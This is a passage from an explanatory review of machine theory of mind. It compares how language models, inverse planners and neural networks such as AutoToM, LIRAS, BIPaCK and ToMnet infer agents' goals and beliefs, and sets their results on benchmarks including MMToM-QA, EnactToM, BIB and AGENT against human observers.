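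The fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often returned no usable answer and reached only 25% accuracy with every action visible.

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, did best. Its early lead over landmark counting is misleading, because with 10% of the plan visible it returned about five goals per problem, while landmark counting returned 1.3. Landmark counting has higher precision until the whole plan is visible. Gusmão and colleagues write that none of the models reliably improves as evidence accumulates, but GPT-OSS does in their own results.

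GPT-4o is as accurate when it sees 100% of a plan's actions as when it sees 10%. The researchers conclude that it relies on background knowledge of typical plans, which can help when few actions are visible, and fails to take in new evidence. This is largely right, but GPT-4o also returned fewer goals when it saw the whole plan, about two instead of about four. Dropping goals at random would have reduced its accuracy to about 19%, so it must have used some information from the extra actions. On Dock-Worker Robots it apparently used none, since with the entire plan visible it was right 25% of the time, the same as if it had picked that many goals at random.

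The models' explanations show some of what went wrong, although the models wrote them after giving their scores and may not have reached their answers that way. GPT-4o identified a block as relevant but then ignored it in the scores, and it tended to favour the first goal on the list. GPT-OSS usually worked out how the blocks would stand after the observed actions and looked for the goal that matched best, but it sometimes mistook a halfway arrangement for the final one. In one problem, GPT-5.4 correctly inferred that two of the three observed actions put block P on block A, and it chose the only goal that included this. In another, it had the whole plan but still worked out the wrong ten-block stack.

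The test probably understates what some of the models can do. The instructions didn't mention that actions might be missing, so GPT-OSS and Qwen sometimes treated a gap in the record as an impossible sequence. GPT-OSS also generated between 7,000 and 11,000 tokens, or pieces of text, per problem, while GPT-5.4 generated about 1,200, including its scores and explanation, which left little room for reasoning. GPT-5.4 was OpenAI's strongest model at the time, but its results here may reflect how long it reasoned more than its ability.

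It is also unclear how much the models depend on familiar names, because Gusmão and colleagues did not repeat the test with the names disguised. Corrêa (2025) made this comparison for planning in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 problems with ordinary names, compared with 234 for the best conventional planner. Gemini solved fewer when the names were disguised but remained competitive with the best planners. Familiar names therefore help a strong model to plan but aren't essential, and the same may be true of recognising goals.

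### Building an inverse planner from a question

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) designed AutoToM to answer questions about any mental state without a programmer choosing the variables in advance. It did badly with small language models in the comparison with ROTE. It does much better with GPT-4o.

In one of their examples, a man called Mark walks into a kitchen, opens and closes the stove and four cabinets, and is about to open the microwave. If he has been trying to get a salmon, does he think there is one in the microwave? AutoToM answers in five steps:

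1. The language model splits the record into 23 steps, one per action, and identifies whose mental state the question is about and which kind it is, here a belief.
2. It chooses the variables it needs. In this case they are the state of the kitchen, what Mark sees, what he believes, what he wants and what he does.
3. It proposes a few possible values for each hidden variable, such as "Mark thinks the salmon is in the microwave", and discards unlikely ones.
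4. It estimates the probabilities that connect the variables. For example, how likely is Mark to open the microwave if he wants salmon but doesn't think there is any inside? An ordinary program then combines these numbers by Bayes' rule.
5. The program checks whether the answer is certain enough. If it isn't, AutoToM adds another variable or includes an earlier action, and tries again.

AutoToM starts with the most recent action, which is enough here. Mark would be unlikely to open the microwave if he thought the salmon was elsewhere, so AutoToM estimates a 0.998 probability that he thinks it is inside.

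The check in the fifth step uses the formula

utility = −H − 0.02 × number of hidden variables,

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty. H is 0 for a certain answer and 0.693 for an even split between two. AutoToM accepts an answer when the utility is at least −0.693. Mark's case has three hidden variables and a utility of −0.074, so it passes easily.

A second example shows how AutoToM adds variables. A florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM first models only the state of the roses, what Kavya sees and what she believes. This model gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks the roses are fresh, and its utility is too low. AutoToM then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet, and the probability rises to 0.97, because she wouldn't use roses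 she knew were damaged.

AutoToM's threshold is lenient, since with three hidden variables it accepts an answer to a two-way question once the answer's probability reaches about 0.67. The formula also favours certainty regardless of correctness, so a confident mistake passes as easily as a confident correct answer. The language model's estimates replace the planner, so they need not be consistent with the effort the actions would require of the agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

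### Household searches

Mark's search comes from *MMToM-QA*, a benchmark by Jin, Wu and colleagues (2024). It has 600 questions about 134 videos of simulated people looking for objects at home, each with a written description of the rooms and actions. Half of the questions are about beliefs and half are about goals, and each question has two possible answers. To measure human performance, the researchers recruited 180 people to answer a sample of 120 questions.

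The table includes BIP-ALM, which Jin and colleagues introduced with the benchmark. Guessing would score 50%.

| Observer | Year of study | Beliefs | Goals | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2024 | 97.5% | 88.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4V, asked directly | 2024 | 55.3% | 34.7% | 44.0% |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 2024 | 80.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 2025 | 55.7% | 32.3% | 44.0% |
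| Gemini 2.0 Pro, asked directly | 2025 | 57.0% | 44.7% | 50.8% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 2025 | 88.7% | 62.3% | 75.5% |

When asked directly about goals, all three language models did worse than random guessing, so their mistakes must have been systematic. In one type of question, a person opens a container and closes it without taking anything. For example, Mary looks into a cabinet that holds a bag of chips and shuts it, so she evidently wants something else. GPT-4V answered only 4% of these questions correctly, compared with 83% for people. Jin and colleagues suspect that it assumes the goal must be something in the container. GPT-4V was also right only 13% of the time when the person had a false belief about what was inside.

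BIP-ALM relies on the language model for less than AutoToM does. The researchers fix the variables in advance, and each question supplies the two hypotheses to compare. Other components turn the video and text into statements such as "the apple is in the fridge". A small language model then estimates only how probable each observed action would be under each hypothesis. This approach more than makes up for the model's small size. LLaMA 2 scored 50.3% when given the questions directly, with only the text.

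The researchers had trained BIP-ALM's language model on similar simulated households, which gave it an advantage. But a video model trained on the same households still did no better than chance, so the training can't explain the whole improvement.

On this benchmark, AutoToM was slightly less accurate when it chose the variables automatically than a version that always included beliefs and goals, which scored 79.8%. On another benchmark, with two people interacting, that fixed version scored only 50.8% and the full AutoToM 81.4%. A version that considered only the last action scored 74.3% on the household searches, almost as high as the full system. Baker and colleagues' maze study likewise found that the last move carried most of the information about the goal.

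These scores are for models from 2023 to early 2025, and newer models may do much better when asked directly.

### Letting the model write the world

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS, a system in which a language model turns a description of a situation into code. The code specifies which actions are possible, what they do, what the agent might want and what it can see. The language model also converts each picture into a grid of objects. An extended version of SIPS then plans for the agent and infers its beliefs, goals or costs by Bayes' rule, so the language model estimates no probabilities.

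Ying and colleagues tested LIRAS in mid-2025 on three kinds of animated scene: the food trucks, a maze with doors, keys and gems, and an astronaut who crosses different terrains and can collect packages. In the maze, they changed the rules given in words but kept the pictures the same. The table shows how closely each system's answers correlated with people's. LIRAS used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model. The third column shows a version in which Gemini wrote the same code but then answered the questions itself. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the test, answered directly.

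| What people judged | LIRAS | LIRAS without Bayesian inference | Gemini 2.0 Flash | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: cost of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Maze: each key opens one door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
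| Maze: keys are reusable | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Maze: keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Maze: two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.81 |

Gemini's improvement clearly comes from the Bayesian calculation, since writing the code without it helped much less. The o3 model did slightly better than LIRAS on three of the eight judgements, though by margins too small to be reliable, and clearly worse on several others.

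In one maze, people's inferences depended on whether keys could be reused. An agent walks up and turns right towards a blue key. When each key could open only one door, people thought the agent probably wanted gem B, because a closer blue key was available for reaching the other gems. Once they learned that keys were reusable, they judged gems A and B almost equally likely, since the key on the right could now open both doors on the way to A. LIRAS made the same adjustment. o3 did roughly the reverse, rating A and B about equal when keys were single-use and favouring B when they were reusable.

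LIRAS examined the pictures one square at a time, while o3 had to interpret whole scenes, so o3 may have made some of its errors by misreading the pictures. Ying and colleagues didn't test o3 as the code-writer or give it LIRAS's version of the scenes. Their scores also measure agreement with human observers, who could be wrong about what the agent wanted.

### Using an inference

Identifying someone's mental state helps an observer predict their behaviour only if the observer applies that knowledge. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) calls the ability to identify a mental state explicit theory of mind, and the ability to use that knowledge to predict or judge behaviour applied theory of mind. Some people with certain clinical conditions can identify mental states but struggle to apply what they know. *SimpleToM* (2024) uses short stories to test language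 models for the same gap, and two studies from 2026 look for it in agents that have to act.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) placed teams of language-model agents in simulated houses. Each agent had some private information, could enter only certain rooms and could send only a few messages. In one task, only one agent knows which cabinet an object should go on, and it has to tell its partners before they run out of messages. The researchers included a task only if a team could complete it when every agent had all the information. They recorded whether the team completed the task, then asked the agents what their partners knew.

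The table shows the average over three attempts at each task, in May 2026.

| Model | Standard tasks completed | Belief questions correct | Hard tasks completed | Belief questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Average of all seven models | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

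No model completed any of the hard tasks in all three attempts. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report what their partners know but can't reliably use it. The standard tasks don't show this gap. On average, the models' completion rate on these tasks was about the same as their accuracy on belief questions, and both Gemini models did better on the tasks than on the questions.

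The way the researchers made the hard tasks may explain much of the difference. Models had already failed 90% of the example tasks used to generate them, compared with 80% for the standard set. This would tend to lower the completion rate more than accuracy on the belief questions.

Their review of 40 failures is more direct evidence. In 37, the agents mishandled information about one another. One agent sent the location of the right cabinet only after its partners had used the wrong one. Another repeatedly asked a partner to do something in a room the partner couldn't enter. Some of these failures may come from not planning ahead when agents can send few messages, since giving every agent all the information also removes the need to send any. The benchmark also tests how agents respond to what their partners know, not whether they can infer a goal by watching.

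*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, August 2026) comes closer to that. Two agents share a room with two boxes, one of which contains money. One agent knows which box has the money and has to help or mislead the other through its movements, gaze, facial expressions and a few spoken answers. After ten rounds, the box nearer to the uninformed agent opens.

Most of the eleven vision-language models, which take both images and text, gave no clear signals in the informed role. InternVL-14B did, by moving and looking towards the correct box when it was supposed to help. But when it played the uninformed agent, its final choice was almost unrelated to those signals. Some other models tended to choose the box on one side.

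The researchers also tested PCM-LLM, a system with a separate, hand-designed component for reasoning about beliefs. When a competitor went for the money without trying to deceive, PCM-LLM scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means that the uninformed agent always follows the other's signals and 0 means that its choices are unrelated to them. Training InternVL to copy PCM-LLM's individual actions did not teach it to follow signals.

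PCM-LLM's success shows that the task is possible, but not that language models need such a component, because PCM-LLM also differs from them in other ways. The vision-language models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and no people played the game for comparison. Despite the paper's title, none of its main measures tests what the agents believed, so an agent that went to the wrong box may have misread the signals or understood them but failed to act on them.

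## Do machines predict other agents better than people do?

Researchers compare machines with people on both accuracy and agreement with human judgments, and a claim that a machine predicts "as well as people" may refer to either. Suppose seven out of ten people watching the doctor in the corridor expect her to go to the pharmacy, but she goes to the laboratory. A machine that gives the pharmacy a probability of 0.7 matches the human judgments perfectly, including their mistake, while one that predicts the laboratory is right but is a poor model of how people judge.

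Researchers need a record of the agent's true goal or next move to measure a machine's accuracy, but they need only people's answers to measure its agreement with people. They can therefore measure agreement using animated characters, which have no real beliefs to be right or wrong about. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly. A correlation doesn't depend on scale, so a machine whose probabilities ranged only from 0.4 to 0.6 could correlate perfectly with people whose ratings ranged from 0 to 1.

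### Predicting what rescuers will do

Jain, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Human Strategies in Simulated Search and Rescue Task*, compared the accuracy of machine and human predictions. They built a damaged office building in the video game Minecraft, with 26 rooms, corridors and other areas, and placed 20 victims in it. The five with critical injuries took longer to treat and could die before help came, but saving them earned more points. Eight people played the rescuer three times each, for up to 15 minutes each time. They had the original floor plan, which didn't show the collapsed passages or the new holes in the walls. The researchers discarded incomplete records, leaving 18 trajectories.

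The observers had to predict the rescuer's triage strategy (treating the critically injured first or treating whoever came first) and which area the rescuer would enter next. Fifty people recruited online each watched clips of one rescuer's view of the game, with an overhead map beside it, and answered both questions at ten moments. The next clip showed them what the rescuer had done.

One of the machine observers was a hand-written rule. It gave every answer equal weight at first and adjusted the weights when certain events occurred. If the rescuer ignored a victim with minor injuries, "critical first" gained weight, and if the rescuer treated that victim on sight, "whoever comes first" gained weight. For locations, the rule weighted the areas connected to the current one by their distance and number of exits, and lowered the weight of areas the rescuer had already visited.

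The other machine observers were neural networks. Eighteen trajectories are far too few to train a network, so the researchers trained theirs mostly on simulated rescuers. They gave these rescuers habits they had noticed in a few pilot players, such as planning room by room and searching nearby areas first.

| Observer | Triage strategy | Next location |
|---|---|---|
| People | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| Neural networks | 70.7% | 67.0% |
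| Hand-written rule | 98.8% | 68.5% |

The networks' lead on triage is small. The best of the three networks scored 70.7%, and the other two scored 67.4% and 63.0%, so one did worse than people. The human figure comes from about 500 answers, which would give a margin of error of about four percentage points if the answers were independent. The true margin is wider, because the answers concern only 18 trajectories by at most eight rescuers.

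People and machines also faced different tests. The machines predicted at every relevant moment, whereas the people saw only a sample of moments, which may have been harder or easier than the rest. In the one published sequence of rooms, the rescuer often steps back into a hallway after searching a room, which anyone who knows the building can predict. A test with more of these moments would produce higher scores.

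The rule's 98.8% is less impressive than it looks, because the events it counts almost define the two strategies. Treating minor injuries on sight, for example, is nearly the same as treating whoever comes first. Jain and colleagues present the rule as an upper bound, not as a fair competitor. Still, its score suggests that the trajectories contained nearly all the information needed to tell the strategies apart, and that the people watching them missed much of it.

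Knowing which events mattered helped much less in predicting locations. The network received only the list of areas visited so far, without a map, and its accuracy was within two points of the rule's. Both were wrong about a third of the time, which the researchers attribute to randomness in the rescuers' choices. Neither network has a variable for what the rescuer believes, and critics have questioned whether rescue tasks like this one require reasoning about mental states.

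### Finding the misinformed rescuer

*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2021) used a similar building but studied beliefs directly. Teams of three could leave numbered markers near the rooms. Two players had a legend in which marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victim here". The third player's legend swapped these meanings, and nobody told the players that their legends might differ. The observer had to work out which player had the swapped legend.

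The researchers' program, ToMCAT, has separate variables for each player's legend, the legend the team has adopted, and whether each player has just noticed a victim. If a player puts down marker 2 within seconds of a victim coming into view, ToMCAT raises the probability that this player has the common legend. If no victim has been in view for a while, the same marker raises the probability that the player has the swapped legend.

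ToMCAT identified the misinformed player in 65% of missions left out of its training, compared with 33% for guessing. Human observers judged only 12 other missions. On those, ToMCAT was right 41% of the time and people 33%, which apparently means five missions and four. The paper reasonably describes the two as comparable, but the people did no better than guessing.

The scoring was also slightly unfair to the people. The researchers combined several observers' answers for each mission and counted the mission as wrong if three observers named three different players, although picking one of those answers at random would have been right a third of the time.

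ToMCAT's errors came mostly from teams that hardly used the markers or used them in their own way. One player, for example, put marker 2 on rooms with rubble to clear. ToMCAT has no variable for rubble, so it could only count this as evidence of the swapped legend.

### An observer with a human-like memory

Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021), in *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, designed an observer to predict the way people do, mistakes included. They based it on instance-based learning theory, according to which people make decisions by recalling similar situations and how those turned out. Each memory consists of a position, an action and an outcome. The observer recalls a memory more readily when its activation is high:

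activation = ln Σ (steps since the observation)^−0.5 + random noise, summed over every time the observer saw it.

Compared with an observation from the last step, one from four steps ago adds half as much to the sum, and one from 100 steps ago adds a tenth as much. Recent and frequent events therefore contribute most. The observer averages the remembered outcomes of each possible action, giving more weight to memories that are easier to recall, and predicts the action with the highest average. Nguyen and Gonzalez used the theory's standard settings without tuning them to human data.

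The agents in the test had learned by trial and error to reach one of four coloured objects on a grid. After watching an agent in one grid, the observer predicted its first move and final object in a new one. The agent's favourite object was at most one step further away than the nearest alternative in simple grids, and at least four steps further in complex ones. The observer predicted the right object 60% of the time in simple grids and 35% in complex ones, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of this drop came from the agents, which were more likely to end up at a nearby object by mistake when their favourite was far away.

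Nguyen and Gonzalez then gave 198 people 20 practice rounds and asked them to make the same predictions in six new grids. The differences between people and the machine were not statistically significant at any level of difficulty. However, the margin of error on the machine's scores alone was eight or nine percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. If the two were equally accurate, people learned as much from 20 practice rounds as the machine did from 500 training episodes, though people could see the whole grid while the machine learned about it one step at a time.

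The participants also answered questions about false beliefs, nested beliefs ("X believes that Y thinks…") and other people's points of view. Their scores had no significant correlation with how well they predicted the agents. Six grids per person is a noisy measure of skill, so a weak relationship could exist. But the agents in this test had no false beliefs to work out, and an observer who knew an agent's favourite object knew most of what was needed to predict its behaviour.

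### Making the same judgements as people

The food-truck study measured how closely models agreed with people. Sixteen people rated what the student in each of 73 animations wanted and had believed at the start. Baker and colleagues compared their full model, BToM, with the cue-based MotionHeuristic, the goal-only TrueBelief, and NoCost, which includes beliefs but treats walking as effortless.

In a second experiment, 176 people saw a customer's path but not the food carts, and had to work out which cart was in each of three spots. They knew that he liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one case, he saw the north spot, went to look at the west spot, and returned to the north. Most people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghan in the west and the Colombian in the east. He had left the north to look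 for something better and came back without checking the east, so he must have found his favourite cart closed.

The figures below are correlations with people's average ratings, on animations that the researchers had not used to fit the models.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
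| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

BToM is the only model that does well in all three columns. Leaving out beliefs makes a model worse at matching people's judgements of desires too. MotionHeuristic matches the belief ratings as closely as BToM does, but this is partly because its ratings fall mostly into two clusters, one high and one low, which can produce a high correlation without reproducing the differences within each cluster. It also needed 48 new weights for the second experiment.

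BToM's 0.91 for desires was easier to achieve than it seems, because the 73 animations belong to seven broad types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" or "looks behind the building and comes back", and people's ratings of desires hardly varied within a type. Once the researchers allowed for the type, BToM's finer predictions had almost no relationship with those ratings (0.07), though they were more closely related to ratings of beliefs (0.28). The researchers also left out five animations that made no sense as the behaviour of a rational agent, and people and BToM might have differed most on these.

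### Helping and hindering

Movement cues work less well when one agent's goal depends on another's. In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Ullman, Baker and colleagues showed 20 adults animations of a large agent and a small one in a maze with a flower and a tree. The small agent's goal was to reach one of the two objects. The large agent's goal was either to reach an object itself or to help or hinder the small agent, which it could do by pushing the small agent or, in half of the scenarios, by moving a boulder. The researchers stopped each of the 24 scenarios at four points and asked the adults what the agents' goals were.

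Their inverse planning model defines helping by what the large agent gains from it:

large agent's reward = ρ × small agent's expected reward − cost of the large agent's own actions.

A helper has a positive ρ and a hinderer a negative one. The definition covers any action that makes the small agent better or worse off, because it doesn't refer to pushing or boulders. The rival model uses ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents and whether it is shrinking, with weights fitted to people's answers. The table shows how closely each model's probabilities correlated with people's judgements of the large agent.

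| Judgement | Inverse planning | Movement cues |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Is helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Is hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Helping as opposed to hindering | 0.73 | 0.44 |

A cue-based model can identify when an agent is heading for a tree, and it matches people's judgments of this slightly better than inverse planning does. It can also detect that the large agent is interested in the small one. But helpers and hinderers both approach and touch the small agent, and the model often rated helping and hindering about equally likely when people were sure which it was. When Ullman and colleagues fitted the model to scenarios without a moving boulder and tested it on scenarios with one, its correlation with people's judgments fell to 0.42.

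People and the inverse planning model disagreed in some scenes. In one, the large agent pushes the small agent one step towards the flower and then leaves for the tree. People took the push as strong evidence of helping. It was weaker evidence under the model, because the small agent was nearly there already and a helper could have saved itself the effort. People may be giving credit for a friendly gesture whether or not it was needed, which a model based on effort and reward would not do.

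### When agents push and pull

In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and agreement on the same videos. In each video, two simulated agents of different sizes and strengths move around a room, carrying objects, chasing each other or getting in each other's way. Each agent has one of 36 possible goals, and their relationship is friendly, neutral or adversarial. Because a program generated the videos, the researchers knew the right answers. They showed 100 test videos to 200 people, who named the goal correctly 78% of the time and the relationship 89% of the time.

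Ying and colleagues' model, SIMPLE, adds physics to inverse planning. It estimates both agents' goals, their relationship and their strengths, simulates what would happen, and compares the simulated movements with those in the video. It then revises its estimates, focusing on a stretch of the video that the simulation did not match. Ying and colleagues compared SIMPLE with an inverse planner without physics, a neural network called SocialGNN that they trained on labelled videos, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 language model that also accepts video.

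SIMPLE was the most accurate of the four, and its accuracy in naming goals did not differ significantly from people's in three of the four types of scene. The exception was scenes in which the agents competed for the same object, where it named 59% of the goals correctly, compared with 76% for people. There were few of these scenes, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 41% to 77%. It often mistook a competitor for an agent that only wanted to thwart the other. SocialGNN had more trouble with these scenes and never recognised the relationship as adversarial. Two agents pulling an object in opposite directions move together with it, much as two agents carrying it would.

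SIMPLE's answers also matched people's most closely, with correlations of 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships, while the other models stayed below 0.6. These correlations could still be higher, since the average answers of two random halves of the participants correlated at 0.92 and 0.96. SIMPLE also had an advantage that no observer of real people would have, because it appears to have used the same simulator that generated the videos and so searched for explanations among the kinds of behaviour that had produced them.

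### What infants expect

Infants can't name an agent's goal, but they tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so researchers use looking time to infer what they expected. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns this method into a test for machines. The machine watches a simple shape move around a small maze eight times, then sees two endings, one that fits the shape's earlier behaviour and one that doesn't. It gets the pair right if its prediction error is larger for the ending that doesn't fit, so guessing would score 50%.

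In one test, the shape always goes to the same one of two objects, which is always in roughly the same place. The objects then swap positions. An observer who thinks the shape wants the object will expect it to go to the object's new position, while one who thinks it wants the place will expect it to follow its old path to the other object. In a 1998 experiment, infants of five and nine months looked longer when a hand reached to the old place for a different toy, so they had evidently expected it to reach for the same toy.

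Gandhi and his co-authors tested three networks modelled partly on ToMnet. Two predicted the agent's next action, and one predicted the next frame of the video. The training set contained 28,000 simpler episodes, some of which showed agents consistently choosing one object over another.

| What the observer should expect | Simple action network | Recurrent action network | Video network |
|---|---|---|---|
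| The agent wants the same object after a swap | 26% | 48% | 48% |
| A preference belongs to one agent, not to all | 49% | 48% | 50% |
| An agent takes its second choice only if the first is walled off | 77% | 82% | 74% |
| An agent takes a shorter path once it is available | 94% | 93% | 99% |
| Only agents that were efficient before will be efficient now | 74% | 57% | 50% |
| An agent fetches a key only if a barrier is in the way | 47% | 57% | 63% |

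The networks had learned to find short paths, but they had learned little about individual agents. In about 70% of the swap tests, the two recurrent networks predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whichever object it had chosen before. The simple network scored 26%, well below chance, because it had learned where the agent went rather than which object it chose. The recurrent networks also predicted that agents that had wandered for no reason would move efficiently, whereas infants in earlier studies had no particular expectation about such agents.

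These expectations came from older experiments with hands, toys and puppets, so it was unclear whether infants would understand shapes in a maze. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) tested 11-month-olds on BIB itself. They report that the infants expected the agents to direct their actions towards objects, which the earlier networks had failed to learn. According to a summary published by AAU, an association of American universities, the networks in this study showed no evidence of understanding the motives behind the actions.

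Gandhi and colleagues thought that inverse planning might succeed on BIB but would be hard to apply, because it needs information that the benchmark doesn't supply. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) addresses this difficulty with a Bayesian model.

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021), another benchmark from the same year, did include an inverse planner. It uses three-dimensional animations of agents that jump over walls, climb ramps and cross gaps to reach objects. The tests cover preferences, efficient movement, hidden obstacles and the effort an agent will make for each object. For example, if an agent crosses a medium-sized gap for one object but only a small gap for another, it should choose the first when both are equally easy to reach. For comparison, 300 adults rated how surprising each ending was.

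The inverse planner, BIPaCK, rebuilds each scene in a physics program and plans the path that best balances the value of the objects against the force needed to reach them. The further the agent's path is from the planned one, the more surprising it is. The network, ToMnet-G, is an extension of ToMnet that also predicts the path. The researchers trained both models on every kind of test, then repeated the training with some kinds left out and tested the models on the omitted kinds.

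| Training | People | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every kind of test included | 91% | 90% | 96% |
| One variant of a test left out | not applicable | 65% | 94% |
| One of the four topics left out | not applicable | 71% | 94% |

With full training, ToMnet-G was about as accurate as a typical person, but it made different mistakes. Across the variants of the tests, its accuracy correlated with people's at only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for BIPaCK. It had learned shortcuts. In some variants, the agent always moved away from the object behind the harder obstacle, so the network could succeed without inferring what the agent preferred. When ToMnet-G was trained without the variant in which an agent passes through a solid wall, it ranked only 5% of that variant's pairs correctly, nearly always rating walking through the wall as less surprising than avoiding it.

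BIPaCK's advantage comes partly from what Shu and colleagues built into it, including physics, planning and the assumption that agents want objects. Both machines also received the exact position and size of everything in the scene, while people had to watch the video.

### Where each side has the advantage

Machines do well when a prediction depends on tracking many small events and someone knows which ones matter. Each rescuer's trajectory contained about 300 decision points, which Jain and colleagues considered too many to ask a person to judge, but a program can check them all. Machines also do well when the agents resemble those in their training data, and ROTE's best results compared with human predictors came from simple, repetitive routines.

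With little or no practice, people handle an unfamiliar setting better than machines do. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that infants need only about eight videos of moving shapes before they can apply what they know about agents, whereas a network needs thousands. Adults also have a lifetime of experience of why others do things, which probably explains why they answered 93% of the questions about household searches correctly, well ahead of the machines tested on the same questions up to 2025. People can work from ordinary video, while BIPaCK needs an accurate three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, which a camera in a real corridor may not provide.

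The result can also depend on whether the machine is compared with one person or a group. In AGENT, one person ranked 91% of the pairs correctly, but the average ratings of ten people ranked every pair correctly, ahead of BIPaCK's 96%. In a separate experiment with videos like those used to test SIMPLE, the most common answer in a group identified 97% of the goals, compared with 78% for individuals in the main study. Pooling answers cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but it can't supply information that no observer picked up. People looking for the misinformed rescuer were still at chance after the researchers combined their answers.

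## Do explicit beliefs and desires make predictions more accurate?

A doctor usually has lunch in canteen A. It closed for repairs last week and has since reopened, but the closure notice is still up in the lobby. She reads the notice, wrongly concludes A is still closed, and walks to canteen B. An observer who knows A is open has to explain why she went to B and predict where she will go once a colleague tells her the truth.

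Suppose someone prefers A to B but goes to B because she doesn't know that A is open. A goal-only predictor treats her as if she knew, so it infers from her choice that she prefers B. It still predicts that she will go to B after she learns that A is open, because it has no variable for her beliefs.

A belief-desire predictor can weigh two explanations. Suppose that, before she set off, it gave a probability of 0.8 to her preferring A and 0.5 to her thinking A was closed. She is certain to walk to B if she prefers B, and has a 50% chance of doing so if she prefers A. After seeing the walk, the probability that she prefers A is

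0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.67,

so the observer expects her to go back to A when she learns that it is open. This answer depends on the observer knowing about the notice. If it had given only a 0.05 chance that she thought A was closed, the result would be 0.17, and it would expect her to stay with B.

If she has gone to B for several days, a behaviour-only predictor predicts B again, without modelling why she went there. It will probably keep predicting B until she has returned to A a few times, unless its training data included people who heard similar news and its input shows her hearing it.

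As long as the doctor still thinks A is closed, all three observers correctly predict B. A belief variable can improve their accuracy mainly around the time her belief forms or changes.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) illustrates the goal-only predictor's problem with a small programming language for modelling how people reason about each other. A friend must guess what is in a candy box that contains a pencil. In the full language, a "thinks" statement gives the friend a separate belief based on the label, and the model predicts that the friend will guess candy. A reduced version lacks this statement, so the closest a programmer can get is to give the friend direct access to what the observer knows, and the model predicts that the friend will guess pencil.

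### Predicting false beliefs without a belief variable

Psychologists often test children's understanding of false beliefs with a story about two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will expect her to look in the basket.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of this test for ToMnet, which has no belief variable, using the agents that had a memory but a limited view. Each time an agent reached the marked square it had to visit before its favourite object, the four objects had a one in ten chance of instantly swapping places. ToMnet's input included every swap, even those the agent didn't see.

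The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 agents and tested it on 40 others. In specially designed mazes, an agent saw its favourite object, walked away from it to the marked square, and then had to decide whether to turn back. A swap within the agent's view made it much less likely to return to the old location, while a swap out of view didn't change its next move. ToMnet predicted both patterns.

It also did well in ordinary mazes, though it gave some weight to swaps too far away for the agent to see. It correctly predicted that agents who missed a swap would change course later. After training on agents with different fields of view, it could judge from an agent's past episodes how far that agent could see.

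The results were much the same when ToMnet's training included no swaps, which surprised the researchers. The training agents had limited sight in every episode, so ToMnet could still learn that an agent's next move doesn't depend on things outside its view. A simple rule that distant changes matter less would also produce much of this pattern.

The experiment shows that a network can predict the effects of false beliefs without a belief variable, but not whether such a variable would make its predictions more accurate. The later version of ToMnet also learned to predict the agents' reported beliefs from their behaviour. These reports were the probabilities the agents gave for each object being in each of the 121 squares or missing. The researchers don't report whether learning to predict beliefs improved ToMnet's predictions of what the agents did.

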